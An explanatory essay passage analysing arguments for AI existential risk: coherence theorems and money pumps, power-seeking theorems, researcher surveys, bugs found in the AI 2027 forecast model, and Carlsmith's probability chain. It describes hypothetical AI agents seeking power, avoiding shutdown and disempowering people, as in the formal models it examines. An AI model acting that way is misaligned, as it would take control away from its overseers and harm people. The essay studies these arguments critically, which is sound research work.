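Nadia can protect herself by never taking anything she likes less than something she has already turned down. Once she has given up Rome with breakfasts, she refuses Rome without them and keeps the Norway trip, which she doesn't like any less. Her preferences are still incomplete, but she has not chosen a dominated strategy.

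Thornley proves that this rule never forces an agent to act against its preferences, as long as its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can plan ahead. Suppose the rule did force it to. The agent has turned down A and now has to choose between B and C. The rule forbids B because B is worse than A, which leaves the agent with C, which it likes even less than B. By transitivity, C is also worse than A. An agent that planned ahead would have seen that B and C were both worse than A, and would have taken A at the start.

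Under those conditions, Nadia is a counterexample to the claim that every agent that fails to maximise expected utility is liable to choose dominated strategies. So the cited theorems don't state the claim, and no one could prove it without adding a premise.

The philosopher Johan Gustafsson offers such a premise in a 2022 book that defends all four axioms with money pumps. The premise is that whether a choice is rational depends only on what can still happen. Nadia's rule violates this because it makes her decision depend on what she gave up earlier. Thornley answers that the argument about AI depends on a prediction of what advanced agents will do, and that they would have good reason to follow a rule that protects them from waste without going against their preferences. Gustafsson's money pumps for the other three axioms also assume completeness.

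### What the replies disputed

Many replies on the forum LessWrong objected to the essay's title. One commenter said that the theorems are real and plainly relevant to whether an agent is coherent, whatever they are called. The commenter compared the title to claiming that there are no impossibility theorems about voting because the assumptions of Arrow's theorem do not always hold. Thornley replied that people could use "coherence theorem" for whatever they liked, but that anyone who said the cited theorems link expected utility to dominated strategies had made a mistake they could have avoided by looking up the theorems.

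Thornley's account of what the theorems say seems right, and the critics mostly accepted it, but they were less willing to accept that people had misreported the theorems. A short description in English always leaves out some of a theorem's assumptions, and a reader might assume completeness without being told. Thornley collected passages from more than a dozen works, and they differ a good deal, so a judge would have to rule on each one separately. In a 2008 paper, the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro described a theorem on which a system can always represent its preferences by expected utility unless it has "vulnerabilities" that make it lose resources for nothing, which is almost word for word the missing theorem. Another passage says only that an agent must be consistent in some way or pay some penalty, which is vague enough to be true.

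Critics of the title of Thornley's essay also said that nobody believed every advanced AI must maximise expected utility exactly, since a system could have a tiny inconsistency that never came up. Thornley replied that he was attacking a weaker claim, that for every agent that does not maximise expected utility exactly, there is at least one possible situation in which it would choose a dominated strategy.

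One commenter tried to supply the missing proof. If an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a trader can keep charging it a penny for each swap around the cycle. If it has no preference between two things, the trader can swap them in whichever direction helps the trader. These two steps were meant to establish completeness and transitivity, with the complete class theorem supplying the rest of the proof. Nadia's rule blocks the second step. Thornley also objected that the first step rules out only cycles, which is not enough for transitivity, because an agent might prefer A to B and B to C but have a preferential gap between A and C.

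Another commenter then built a money pump for that case. The agent picks C over A, pays a penny to move up to B, and pays another to move up to A, which it could have had for free. Thornley answered that an agent that knew which trades it would face would take A immediately. But Thornley had become less sure that advanced AI agents would know this, and granted that the money pump seems to work if they don't. The commenter also noticed that the agent would pay a penny to avoid being offered further trades. Thornley was inclined to call this irrational, but it is not a dominated strategy.

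Several commenters argued that an agent that sticks to its past choices will eventually behave as if its preferences were complete, and that decision theory concerns only behaviour. Thornley accepted that this could happen after enough varied choices, but thought it might take a very long time. Behaviour alone doesn't show whether an agent is wasting anything. If an AI pays to trade vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate and chocolate for vanilla, it wastes money if it cares only about flavours, but not if it enjoys that sequence of trades.

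Others doubted that a powerful system would leave gaps in its preferences, since it would have the resources to think harder about which of two things it valued more. Thornley's defenders replied that people have such gaps and are still intelligent, and that working out complete preferences could take a lot of work. No theorem settles whether the AI systems that people will build will have these gaps.

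Even a true coherence theorem might not have been enough to support the larger argument. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* sets out an objection based on the fact that any sequence of behaviour is consistent with maximising some expected utility. For example, a robot that twitches all day could be maximising expected utility if it values exactly those twitches. So we can't predict that a system will be dangerous from the fact that it maximises expected utility without also specifying what it values.

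### Theorems about power

Turner, who with colleagues proved a theorem about agents that keep their options open, had to correct his own interpretation of an earlier result. In late 2019 he claimed in the title of a post that seeking power is "provably" useful for most goals in a certain class of models. Researchers Rohin Shah and Vanessa Kosoy pointed out a problem, and Turner explained it in *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence* with an example Shah had suggested.

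Suppose college leads to two careers and trade school leads to a third, but trade school graduates can still go to college. Trade school gives more power, meaning the ability to achieve goals in general, because it leaves all three careers open. But if each career is equally likely to be the one a person wants most, two people in three should go straight to college. So it is not true in general that agents head for the states that give them the most power.

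Turner knew of no error in the proofs. One of them related the probability that a set of options is best to the power those options contribute, but the definition of that contribution already included the probability. He softened the earlier post, and "provably" in its title later became "often".

The 2021 paper by Turner and colleagues contains more general theorems. They model an agent that moves between states and collects a reward in each. The power of a state *s* is

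Power(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V\*(*s*) − R(*s*)]

Here R(*s*) is the reward for being in state *s*, and V\*(*s*) is the total reward the agent collects from then on if it acts as well as possible. The discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The average is over the rewards the states might have, and the fraction at the front keeps the result finite.

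For example, a robot might have to choose between switching itself off for good and entering a room where it can move freely between two places. The three states (off and the two places) have rewards of 3, 1 and 0, in an unknown order. In this case, the formula for power gives the best reward the robot can keep collecting, averaged over the six possible orders. If the robot is off, it can only collect that state's reward, so its power is 4/3. In the room it can pick the better of two places, so its power is 7/3. Entering the room is also the better choice in four of the six orders.

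The theorems generalise this example to other choices that keep more options open. Thorstad argues in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), and again in the 2026 paper, that this result is much weaker than the argument from power-seeking requires. His objections are partly about what the theorems state and partly about whether they apply to the systems people will build.

| Complaint | What it concerns | What would settle it |
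|---|---|---|
| The theorems are about keeping options open, not about disempowering people. | What the theorems state | Reading them |
| "Power" means being well placed to collect rewards, whatever earns them. | What the theorems state | Reading the definition |
| "Most" refers to rearrangements of rewards, not to systems that anyone is likely to build. | What the theorems state | Reading the definition |
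| The models are too simple for a system clever enough to outwit humanity. | Fit to real systems | Evidence about how advanced systems decide |
| Designers would not choose rewards blindly. | Fit to real systems | Evidence about how well they can shape a system's goals |
| Advanced systems may understand and care that disempowering people is wrong. | Fit to real systems | Evidence about their behaviour |

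The second complaint matters because readers tend to take "power" to mean power over others. In the model, an agent that wants only to save whales counts as seeking power if it puts itself in a better position to save them.

Thorstad illustrates the third complaint with an agent that values shutdown most highly. Most rearrangements of its values would make it avoid shutdown, but the agent acts on the values it has, so it shuts down. The number of these rearrangements matters only if the agent could easily have ended up with one of them. Similarly, a decent person is unlikely to mistreat an old lady who is trying to cross the road, even though there are many ways to do so.

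Thorstad also replaces the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. If the robot's "off" state became five such connected states, there would be seven states in all, and the highest reward would be in Dreamland in five cases out of seven. By the same reasoning as before, most agents would now choose to count sheep for ever. A defender could accept this, but then the danger would be easy to fix. Or the defender could say that a sophisticated agent would see little difference between counting sheep and being off, but then the number of states is a poor guide to what agents will do. The example does not refute the theorem, but it is a strong objection to using the theorem's count as a forecast.

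An older theorem, by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, depends even more visibly on its inputs. It divides the universe into regions and gives the agent a score for what happens in each. If nothing that happens in a region can change the agent's score by more than 5 points, and using the region's resources elsewhere would gain it 8, the agent will take them. Thorstad calls this plausible but unsurprising, and compares it to grinding up coffee beans every morning because he cares little for them. If people live in the region and what happens there could change the score by 20 points, the theorem no longer implies that the agent will take their resources.

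Thorstad says that it would be simple for designers to give the human region a large weight. That is true in the model, where they only have to write down a number, but the two sides disagree about whether designers can reliably give a trained system such a goal. As evidence that current systems understand morality, Thorstad told the language model GPT-4o to imagine that it was superintelligent and that its sole aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused. This is some evidence about what GPT-4o understands, but little about what it would do as an agent with real opportunities.

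Tarsney reaches a more favourable result by asking which lotteries over final outcomes an agent could bring about. An agent with randomly generated goals is more likely than not to choose a position that offers every lottery another does and some more. If the position widens the choice in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it, and will accept at least a small risk to reach it. This gives some support to the idea that survival is useful for most goals, because a destroyed agent can bring about only one lottery, which it could usually have had by staying alive and doing nothing. The same reasoning applies to information, since an agent that gives up nothing to get it can always ignore it.

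We cannot rank every choice by how much power it gives, because gaining some options usually means losing others. For example, a raffle might offer a trip to one of four equally likely cities and let a traveller change the odds in one of two ways. The traveller can remove one city, which raises the others to 1/3 each, or raise one city's chance to 1/2, which lowers the others to 1/6 each. A traveller who would enjoy every city but one should remove that city, because this guarantees a trip they like, while boosting a city they like gives only a 5/6 chance. A traveller who would enjoy only one city should boost it, because that gives a 1/2 chance instead of 1/3. So we cannot say which choice gives more power without knowing something about what the traveller wants.

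Power in Tarsney's sense also doesn't have to come at anyone's expense. If a group of friends ordering a pizza would all go along with anyone's suggestion, each of them has absolute power over the toppings. Agents compete for power when they want different things and will not give way.

Tarsney does not claim that real AI systems will have anything like random goals. Tarsney is also sceptical, in a footnote citing Thornley's essay, of the argument that optimisation would weed out every agent that does not maximise expected utility. So anyone who cites the paper as proof that AI agents will seek power over people is misreading it, though its proofs support part of the case for that conclusion.

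### A survey of AI researchers

In March 2023 Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, the founders of the Center for Humane Technology, told an audience that half of AI researchers believe there is at least a 10% chance that humans will go extinct because they cannot control AI. Many people have repeated some version of this claim. It comes from a 2022 survey by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. The group contacted about 4,300 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 738 of them, or 17%, responded.

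Each respondent saw only some of the questions, and only 162 people answered the relevant one. It asked how likely it was that human inability to control advanced AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 10%, so the popular version is correct that at least half of them said 10% or more. But it presents the answers of 162 people as the view of "AI researchers", and it leaves out disempowerment, which some respondents may have thought much more likely than extinction.

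The same survey included a broader question about extinction or disempowerment from AI advances of any kind, and the median answer was 5%. That is lower than the median for the question about losing control of AI, even though the broader event includes the narrower one and so cannot be less likely. Different people answered the two questions, so chance could explain the gap. Naming a cause may also have made the catastrophe easier to imagine. Either way, a writer who wanted a smaller number could have cited the 5%.

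Survey respondents also gave probabilities for the long-run effects of AI that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median probability of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction, was again 5%, but 48% of those who answered put it at 10% or more. "Nearly half of those who answered" would therefore have been a fair summary for this question.

The next survey in the series was much larger, with 2,778 researchers taking part in late 2023. Katja Grace and colleagues published the results in January 2024. The median estimate was again 5% for extinction or disempowerment from AI advances of any kind, and 10% when the question specified an inability to control AI. A new version of the question, about the next hundred years, had a median of 5%. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as human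 extinction.

These figures make the popular claim look less far-fetched than it might seem from a sample of 162. With a random sample of that size, the margin of error on "half" is only about eight percentage points. The low response rate is a bigger problem. Suppose that half of the 17% who responded to the first survey would say 10% or more, but only a fifth of the others would. Then the true figure for everyone the group contacted would be about 25%. Rereading the survey cannot show what the people who never responded would have said.

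## What errors turn up when the calculations are rerun?

Critics can test a forecast produced by a program or a multiplication more thoroughly than a survey, because anyone with the inputs can rerun the calculation, change one input and see how the answer changes. For example, the AI 2027 forecasters published their code, outsiders reran it, and the forecasters then measured how much the corrections changed the result.

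### How the AI 2027 model works

The forecast predicts when a leading company will have an AI that can replace its best coders, called a superhuman coder. The simpler of its two models extrapolates time horizons. An AI's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, where length is the time people take to do the task. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had measured horizons for systems going back to GPT-2. In early 2025 the best system had an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes, meaning it succeeded at four in five tasks of that length.

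The model calculates how many times this horizon must double to reach the length a superhuman coder would need, and how long those doublings will take. Of the two main forecasters, Eli Lifland set the target at ten years of work and Nikola Jurkovic set it at six weeks. Assuming 167 working hours a month, Lifland's target is about 16 doublings from 15 minutes, and Jurkovic's is about 10.

The first doubling takes around four and a half months. With Lifland's settings, each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before in 45% of the runs. In another 45% the doublings all take equally long, and in the remaining 10% each takes longer than the last. The program then adds a few months for making the AI cheap and fast enough, and shortens the total to account for AI helping AI researchers along the way. Because the forecasters were unsure about most of these numbers, the program draws them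 at random from ranges and repeats the calculation many times. The headline result is the median arrival date.

### A missing "minus one"

The bug was in how the model accounted for AI speeding up research. The speedup is expressed as a factor, where 1 means AI gives no help and 1.1 means research goes 10% faster. The forecasters put the factor at about 1.1 in early 2025, and Lifland put it at about 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrives. The program had to fill in the values in between.

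The calculation raised the speed-up factor from 1.1 to 8.5 by multiplying it by the same amount at every step, which makes it √(1.1 × 8.5) ≈ 3.06 halfway through. Lifland had meant to apply this rule only to the part of the factor above 1, which grows from 0.1 to 7.5, and then add the 1 back. That would make the halfway value 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) ≈ 1.87. He reasoned that going from a 10% speed-up to a 20% one should be about as hard as going from 100% to 200%.

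The critic titotal noticed the problem by running the formula backwards. The factor shrinks as the dates get earlier, to about 0.6 in 2022, which would mean that AI tools had made researchers much slower than they would have been without AI. But Jurkovic had written that chatbots and coding assistants made progress in algorithms 3% to 30% faster. Under the intended rule, the part of the factor above 1 shrinks towards zero but never becomes negative, so the factor can't fall below 1.

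At first titotal took this as a sign that the equation was unjustified. Lifland then explained that the program did not do what he had meant. The code offers some support for his account because it stores both numbers with the 1 already subtracted, which would be strange if he had never planned to use them that way. But a judge would not have needed to know what Lifland meant to recognize the error, because a factor of 0.6 contradicted the forecasters' own estimates.

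The faulty value at the midpoint is more than 50% larger than the intended one, but the effect on the forecast is smaller. The program assumes that AI does not speed up the growth of computing power, so it averages this value with 1, and correcting the error lowers the overall pace at the midpoint only from 2.03 to 1.43. An amount of progress that would take 60 months at the 2024 pace, roughly the model's median, takes about 31 months under the faulty rule and about 39 under the intended one. When the forecasters fixed only this bug and reran everything, the median became about nine months later.

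The fix also changed how well the model's curves matched the past. With the bug, the accelerating curve, on which doublings get faster, had fitted METR's older measurements badly, and the steady curve had fitted them fairly well. The steady curve's fit was luck, because its doublings were too fast for the historical record and the bug slowed the model's past research enough to roughly cancel that mistake. Without the bug, the accelerating curve fitted well and the steady curve missed the earliest measurements, which is not the result titotal might have hoped for. The forecasters said the accelerating curve's good fit was also partly luck, because they had not tested it before publishing.

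### An infinite horizon in 45 months

The accelerating curve has a stranger property. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 10% less time, the doublings take 4.5 months, then 4.05, then about 3.65, and so on. Call the total for all of them *S*. Everything after the first term is the same series made 10% smaller, so

*S* = 4.5 + 0.9*S*, and therefore *S* = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months.

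Infinitely many doublings fit into the first 45 months, so the horizon becomes infinite at month 45. The formula gives no sensible answer for any later date. When titotal used it to calculate the horizon in 2030, the result was a complex number. This happens because the formula raises 1 − *t*/45 to a fractional power, where *t* is the number of months since the start, and 1 − *t*/45 is negative after month 45.

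This is not a bug in itself, because the program follows the curve only until it reaches the target, and a formula can be a good approximation for a few years and useless afterwards. The more serious problem is that the 45 months do not depend on the starting horizon. Peter Johnson, another critic, tested this by replacing the 15 minutes with 15 nanoseconds, a horizon 60 billion times shorter. The table shows the effect on the time needed to reach Lifland's target of ten years, before allowing for AI's help.

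| Starting horizon | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 234 months | 45 months |

On the steady curve the far worse AI needs more than 13 extra years. On the accelerating curve it needs eight extra months.

Johnson slightly overstated the problem in concluding that the model was almost entirely insensitive to what AI can do now. Lifland pointed out that in the full model, which mixes the different curves, the median moved from about 2027 to 2035. But the most likely date hardly moved, and another commenter asked whether it made sense to give a 10% chance of a superhuman coder within a year if AI could manage only 15 nanoseconds of work. Lifland first defended the model, then agreed that it behaved unreasonably when the starting horizon was very low.

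This insensitivity affects the median. The initial doubling time ranges from about 2.5 to 9 months, so the accelerating runs must be nearly finished between 25 and 90 months after the start, whatever their horizon was. These make up 45% of the runs, so the median falls in the same period if only another 5% finish early. The headline date therefore depended heavily on two choices, the 45% and the 10%. The original model gave no range for the 10%, although it did for many less important numbers. Johnson thought the summary should have stated all this plainly, and Lifland was open to giving it more prominence.

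The forecasters later answered the nanosecond test in more detail, arguing that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, because how easy it is to double the horizon depends on how capable the AI already is rather than on the date. An AI that started at 15 nanoseconds would then have to reach 15 minutes before its doublings took 4.5 months. Extrapolating backwards from there gives a first doubling of about 16 years and a total of about 160 years to reach 15 minutes.

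That is a sensible way to use such a curve, and it makes the starting horizon matter again. But the published program let users change one number without changing the other, so the test did expose a fault in it. The reply also doesn't change the real forecast, which starts at 15 minutes and so needs no shift. Neither the test nor the reply is evidence about whether doublings will keep getting 10% faster.

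### Smaller corrections

Some other errors were in the argument for the model, not in its code. The forecasters had argued that companies now release models sooner after training them, and that this supported an accelerating trend. titotal showed that it was evidence against one. Suppose two models are released 24 months apart, the first seven months after its training finished and the second only one month after. Their training finished 30 months apart, so progress was slower than the release dates suggest. Lifland agreed to remove the argument.

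Another error was in a graph on the AI 2027 website that showed horizons rising towards a superhuman coder in 2027. The forecasters had drawn the curve separately from their model, as a rough illustration, but readers could easily have assumed that the model produced it. The graph also placed one recent AI at 30 minutes instead of 15. Months later the forecasters found another mistake in the graph. They had meant each doubling of the horizon to be 15% faster than the last, but the code applied the 15% to each doubling of the horizon's logarithm, which happens much less often.

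The forecasters had counted it as slight evidence for their forecast when new AI models landed on this graph's curve. But in 2025 the curve was higher than a typical run of the forecasting model that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, the date in the scenario. An AI model that matched the curve was therefore ahead of that run, and the forecasters could have claimed more support than they did.

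The second, more complicated model began with RE-Bench, a test of skill at AI research. The forecasters fitted an S-shaped curve to past scores to predict when AI would reach 1.5, their estimate of the best human's score. They guessed that the curve would level off at 2.0 and wrote that changing this ceiling made little difference, but they had tried only values from 1.75 to 2.25. titotal pointed out that AI would never reach 1.5 if the ceiling were 1.4. The forecasters then added "within this range" to their claim.

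titotal also found that the program never used the fitted curve. The forecasters typed in their own dates, which the curve had only informed. titotal called the write-up false for leaving this out, then withdrew the word after learning that a table in it did list those dates. Critics need checking too, and here the correction took one look at a table. The forecasters, for their part, agreed that the explanation had been unclear.

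### How far the date moved

The forecasters reported that the combined effect in the time-horizon model, with Lifland's settings, was to move the median arrival of a superhuman coder from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of one arriving by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

Proved errors explain only part of the 27 months. Fixing the interpolation bug alone accounts for about nine. The rest came from other changes that titotal and Johnson had prompted, along with a few smaller ones that the forecasters thought of themselves. Lifland's revised version, for example, gave the 10% a range, let the acceleration begin later in some runs, and treated researchers and computing power in more detail. The forecasters consider these better modelling choices, but nobody could confirm that they are, as one can confirm that a formula is wrong. titotal looked at the revision and thought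 that some of the changes made the model worse.

Several disagreements survived all the corrections:

- **The accelerating curve.** The two sides still disagreed about how much weight it deserved.
- **Double counting.** Johnson argued that if AI is already speeding up research, this could explain the recent rise in horizons, which therefore can't also be evidence for a separate acceleration. Lifland replied that the two effects are distinct and that a model should include both.
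- **Complexity.** titotal counted about nine parameters in the time-horizon model, and there were only 11 measurements to compare it with. The forecasters preferred to include anything that might matter, because otherwise they would have to adjust for it by intuition.
- **The value of the exercise.** titotal objected to people making life decisions on the basis of such a model. The forecasters answered that people have to make those decisions anyway, and that a rough model together with intuition is better than intuition alone.

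One of titotal's calculations shows why rerunning the program could not settle the first of these. titotal fitted two curves to METR's measurements, each with three adjustable numbers, and they fit almost equally well. One curve reached an infinite horizon by 2030, while the other gave a horizon of a few months for that year.

### Errors that made AI look further away

The corrections to AI 2027 mostly made its forecast date later, but corrections can also make a date earlier. An earlier model by Tom Davidson, which inspired many of the AI 2027 forecasters' choices, simulates how AI increasingly takes over the work of improving AI. According to the forecasters, some of the model's key parameters seem to have been far off, and correcting them moves its median date for transformative AI from around 2040 to around 2030. Transformative AI here means AI that changes the world about as much as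 the industrial revolution did.

That is a shift of about ten years, several times larger than the one in AI 2027 and in the opposite direction, but it is less clearly a miscalculation. A wrong parameter is a checkable flaw if it misstates something people can already measure, such as how much computing power a company used last year. Correcting a guess about what a future system will need may only replace it with another guess.

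The forecasters give a second example that is probably of this kind. Ted Sanders, a forecaster at OpenAI, estimated in a sceptical analysis that running a transformative AI would take 100 million to 10 billion times as much computing power as running GPT-4. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, thought this was far too high. Such an overestimate would make transformative AI look uneconomic for many years. Nobody can look up the right figure, because no one has run such an AI.

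### Carlsmith's six numbers

Carlsmith's calculation of the risk from power-seeking AI can be rerun without a program. He gave each of the six premises a probability and multiplied them. Each probability assumes that the premises above it are true, and the last column shows the chance that a premise and all those above it are true.

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability | Main reason for doubt | All so far |
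|---|---|---|---|
| It is possible and affordable to build capable AI agents that plan and understand power | 65% | Progress may be slower | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | Narrower systems may do most jobs just as well | 52% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | Training against visible misbehaviour may go a long way | 21% |
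| Some seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | People may heed smaller failures first | 14% |
| This grows until it disempowers nearly everyone | 40% | $1 trillion is only about six Hurricane Katrinas | 5.4% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | The future may still go well | 5.1% |

Figures like these are easy to misuse if you forget that they are conditional. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a train strike tomorrow. Omar stays at home on 90% of strike days and 10% of other days, so the chance that he stays at home tomorrow is also 50%. The chance that there is a strike and he stays at home is 50% × 90% = 45%. Multiplying the two overall chances would wrongly give 25%, because it ignores that a strike makes him more likely to stay at home.

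Carlsmith's premises are connected in the same way. If companies have strong reasons to build these systems and safe ones are much harder to build, somebody is much more likely to deploy an unsafe one. The 65% for the fourth premise takes this into account. A reader who replaced it with the chance of a trillion-dollar failure estimated without assuming the earlier premises would count the doubts about those premises twice. Doing this at every step means multiplying the figures in the last column, which gives about 0.003%, or 1 in 38,000, a meaningless result even though the multiplication is correct.

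Even someone who understands the rule can get the conditional probabilities wrong by failing to imagine the earlier premises coming true, as in the multiple-stage fallacy. Rerunning the calculation can't detect this error because it is in the inputs.

Rerunning a calculation can show how much the answer depends on the premises. When Carlsmith tried low and high values for them, the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and the central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on Carlsmith's mood and which considerations were in mind. Small disagreements add up quickly. Raising the third and fifth figures from 40% to 56%, for example, would bring the total to 10%.

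In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the overall estimate from 5% to more than 10%. Alex Bates, who studied the report closely, could not find any new figures for the separate premises. Without them, critics can't check the new estimate by redoing the multiplication, as they can with the original 5%.

### Does uncertainty make the product smaller?

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, a 2022 essay by Bates also posted under the name Froolow, makes a careful case that forecasters have overestimated the risk because they multiply single best guesses for each premise and ignore how uncertain each guess is. After accounting for that uncertainty, it puts the chance of a catastrophe from out-of-control AI at about 1.6%.

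The figures came from a survey of 42 people on forums where AI risk is a common topic. They answered six questions much like Carlsmith's, except that the questions had no deadline and respondents could assume that human-level AI would be invented. The average answers were 97.2%, 72.8%, 62.5%, 85.1%, 57.0% and 87.2%, which multiply to 18.7%. The essay's method gave an estimate less than a tenth as large.

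For each of the six questions, the method separately picks one respondent's answer at random. It then multiplies the six answers, and repeats the process 5,000 times. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord used the same technique in 2018 to explain why we see no aliens. If any one of the six answers is very low, the product is very low too, and high answers can't offset it because even multiplying by 100% leaves the product unchanged. About half of the 5,000 products were below 3%.

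This part of the essay is right, but it does not follow that uncertainty lowers the overall probability. When factors are independent, the mean of their product equals the product of their means. Suppose an argument has two independent steps, each equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%. The four equally likely combinations give products of 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. The median is 9%, and three of the four combinations look fairly safe, but the mean is 25%, the same as multiplying the two steps' means of 50%. If there were 100 worlds of each kind, the catastrophe would happen in 1 + 9 + 9 + 81 = 100 of the 400, or a quarter.

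The lower figure instead comes mostly from how the essay summarises its 5,000 products. The 1.6% is the geometric mean of their odds, not their ordinary mean or median. To calculate it, one turns each probability into odds (75% becomes 3 to 1), multiplies all the odds together, takes the 5,000th root and turns the result back into a probability. Very small products pull this average down a long way. The ordinary mean of the same 5,000 products is about 9.6%.

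The 18.7% was not an ordinary mean either, since the six averages behind it were also geometric means of odds. Answers very close to 100% pull that kind of average up. Because the same method raised the 18.7% and lowered the 1.6%, comparing the two does not isolate the effect of uncertainty.

Some of the remaining difference comes from combining answers from different respondents. The table compares those results with the results of multiplying each person's own six answers.

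| What is multiplied | Ordinary mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Each respondent's own six answers | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Answers drawn from different respondents | 9.6% | 1.6% |

Mixing different people's answers lowers the mean because people who are pessimistic about one step tend to be pessimistic about others. In an extreme case, one person answers 10% to all six questions and another answers 99%. Multiplying each person's own answers gives almost zero for the first and 94% for the second, with a mean of 47%. If we instead draw each answer at random from one person or the other, the mean falls to 2.6%, even though the answers themselves are the same.

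Whether to mix different people's answers depends on why they disagree. If the optimist and the pessimist have different overall pictures of how AI will develop, one picture may be roughly right, so it makes sense to keep each person's answers together. If their errors on each question are unrelated, mixing the answers is reasonable. The essay acknowledges that its method is very sensitive to correlations between answers. Its author found only modest correlations in the survey, but agreed in the discussion that they might have cut the result by about half.

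The essay treats its products as worlds we might be living in, each with its own level of risk. For someone who doesn't know which world we are in, the probability of catastrophe is the ordinary mean of those risks. There is a case for using the geometric mean of odds in a different situation, when several forecasters give a probability for the same event. It has done well there in tests against other ways of combining forecasts.

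A commenter showed that 1.6% can't be the right summary of those worlds. The essay gives a 7.6% chance that we live in a world where the risk is above 35%. These high-risk worlds alone add at least 7.6% × 35% ≈ 2.7% to the total risk, which is more than 1.6%. A judge could confirm this without a view on AI or on which average is best for combining forecasts.

The essay emphasizes the spread more than the headline figure, and recommends that funders try to find out whether we live in a low-risk or a high-risk world. That advice depends on the spread rather than the 1.6%, but the spread depends on the most extreme answers. When the essay excludes the highest and lowest 10% of answers to each question, the geometric mean rises from 1.6% to about 7%, and far fewer of the products are close to zero.

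## How much does a proved flaw change the conclusion?

When the AI 2027 forecasters fixed the bug in their program, they could rerun it and get a new date. Finding a flaw in a prose argument doesn't produce a new answer. Suppose a friend says that the museum is shut today because it is Monday, and you point out that it is Tuesday. You have refuted the argument, but the museum may still be shut, perhaps for repairs. How likely that is depends on what else you know about it.

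In *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*, Müller and Cannon conclude that the standard argument for existential risk from AI is invalid, but add that this does not mean there is no such risk. They also think AI with only instrumental intelligence could do very significant damage if people design or use it badly.

### What the other evidence supports

An expert who calculates the probability of a catastrophe is really giving its probability on the assumption that the calculation is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, use a standard formula to allow for the chance that it is not. If X means that the catastrophe happens and A means that the argument is sound, then

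P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

P(X | A) is the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound, and P(X | not A) is its probability if the argument is unsound. "Sound" here means that the argument gives the right probability, so even a sound argument can leave the catastrophe uncertain.

Suppose an argument implies a 50% chance of an AI catastrophe, and you are 80% sure that the argument is sound. If you would put the chance at 10% were the argument unsound, your overall estimate is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.42, or 42%. If a critic then proves a flaw that nobody can repair, the probability that the argument is sound falls to zero, and your estimate falls to 10%. But if other evidence would still leave you at 40% without the argument, your estimate starts at 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.48, or 48%, and falls only to 40%.

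The table adds two more readers of the same argument.

| Confidence that the argument is sound | Chance of catastrophe if it is unsound | Overall chance before the proof | Overall chance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 42% | 10% |
| 80% | 40% | 48% | 40% |
| 80% | 70% | 54% | 70% |
| 20% | 10% | 18% | 10% |

The reader in the last row never trusted the argument much, so proving the flaw barely changes their estimate. The reader in the third row becomes more worried, because the argument was keeping their estimate low. This could happen with Carlsmith's calculation, which gave about 5%. Someone who rejected it and was left with Soares's reasoning, which gave about 77%, would have to raise their estimate.

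So how much a flaw matters depends on what other support the conclusion has, and people disagree about that too. In *Most arguments for AI Doom are either bad or weak*, Logan Zoellner starts from the 13% chance that a prediction market gave and asks for a good reason to move away from it. One commenter replied that the arguments for survival are just as incomplete as the arguments for doom. The commenter starts from about 50% because no species has ever built something smarter than itself. Refuting every published argument on both sides would leave the two almost as far apart as before, because they start from different probabilities.

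### Arguments that a risk is negligible

The formula applies equally to reassuring arguments, the kind Ord and colleagues had in mind. Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the report is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe if it is, the overall chance is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. If the catastrophe happened, it would be much more likely that the report was flawed than that a one-in-a-billion accident had occurred.

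Before a particle collider opened at Brookhaven in the United States, physicists considered whether it might produce "strange matter", which might convert the whole Earth into more of itself. They put the risk below 2 in a billion per year, using a calculation with about 30 steps. If each step had even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the calculation would have about a 0.3% chance of being wrong, which is more than a million times the risk it reported.

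The safety case had a flaw. It relied on the fact that similar collisions happen naturally all the time and have not destroyed the Earth, the Moon or the stars we can see. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that this evidence is weaker than it looks. Nobody is left to observe a planet destroyed by such a collision, so all observers will find their own planet intact, however dangerous the collisions are. After correcting for this, they put the risk below one in a trillion per year. The conclusion still held, with an even lower estimate of the risk, although the correction depends on assumptions of its own, including a complex model of how planets form.

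A small chance of error matters much less when the argument's own figure is moderate. It might turn 10% into 10.001%. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) notes that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. But so is the chance that an argument about future AI is unsound, so the formula is still useful here. It also limits how confident a pessimist should be. If you are 90% sure that an argument for a 99% chance of catastrophe is sound, and would say 30% if it were unsound, your overall figure should be about 92%.

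### Theory, model and calculation

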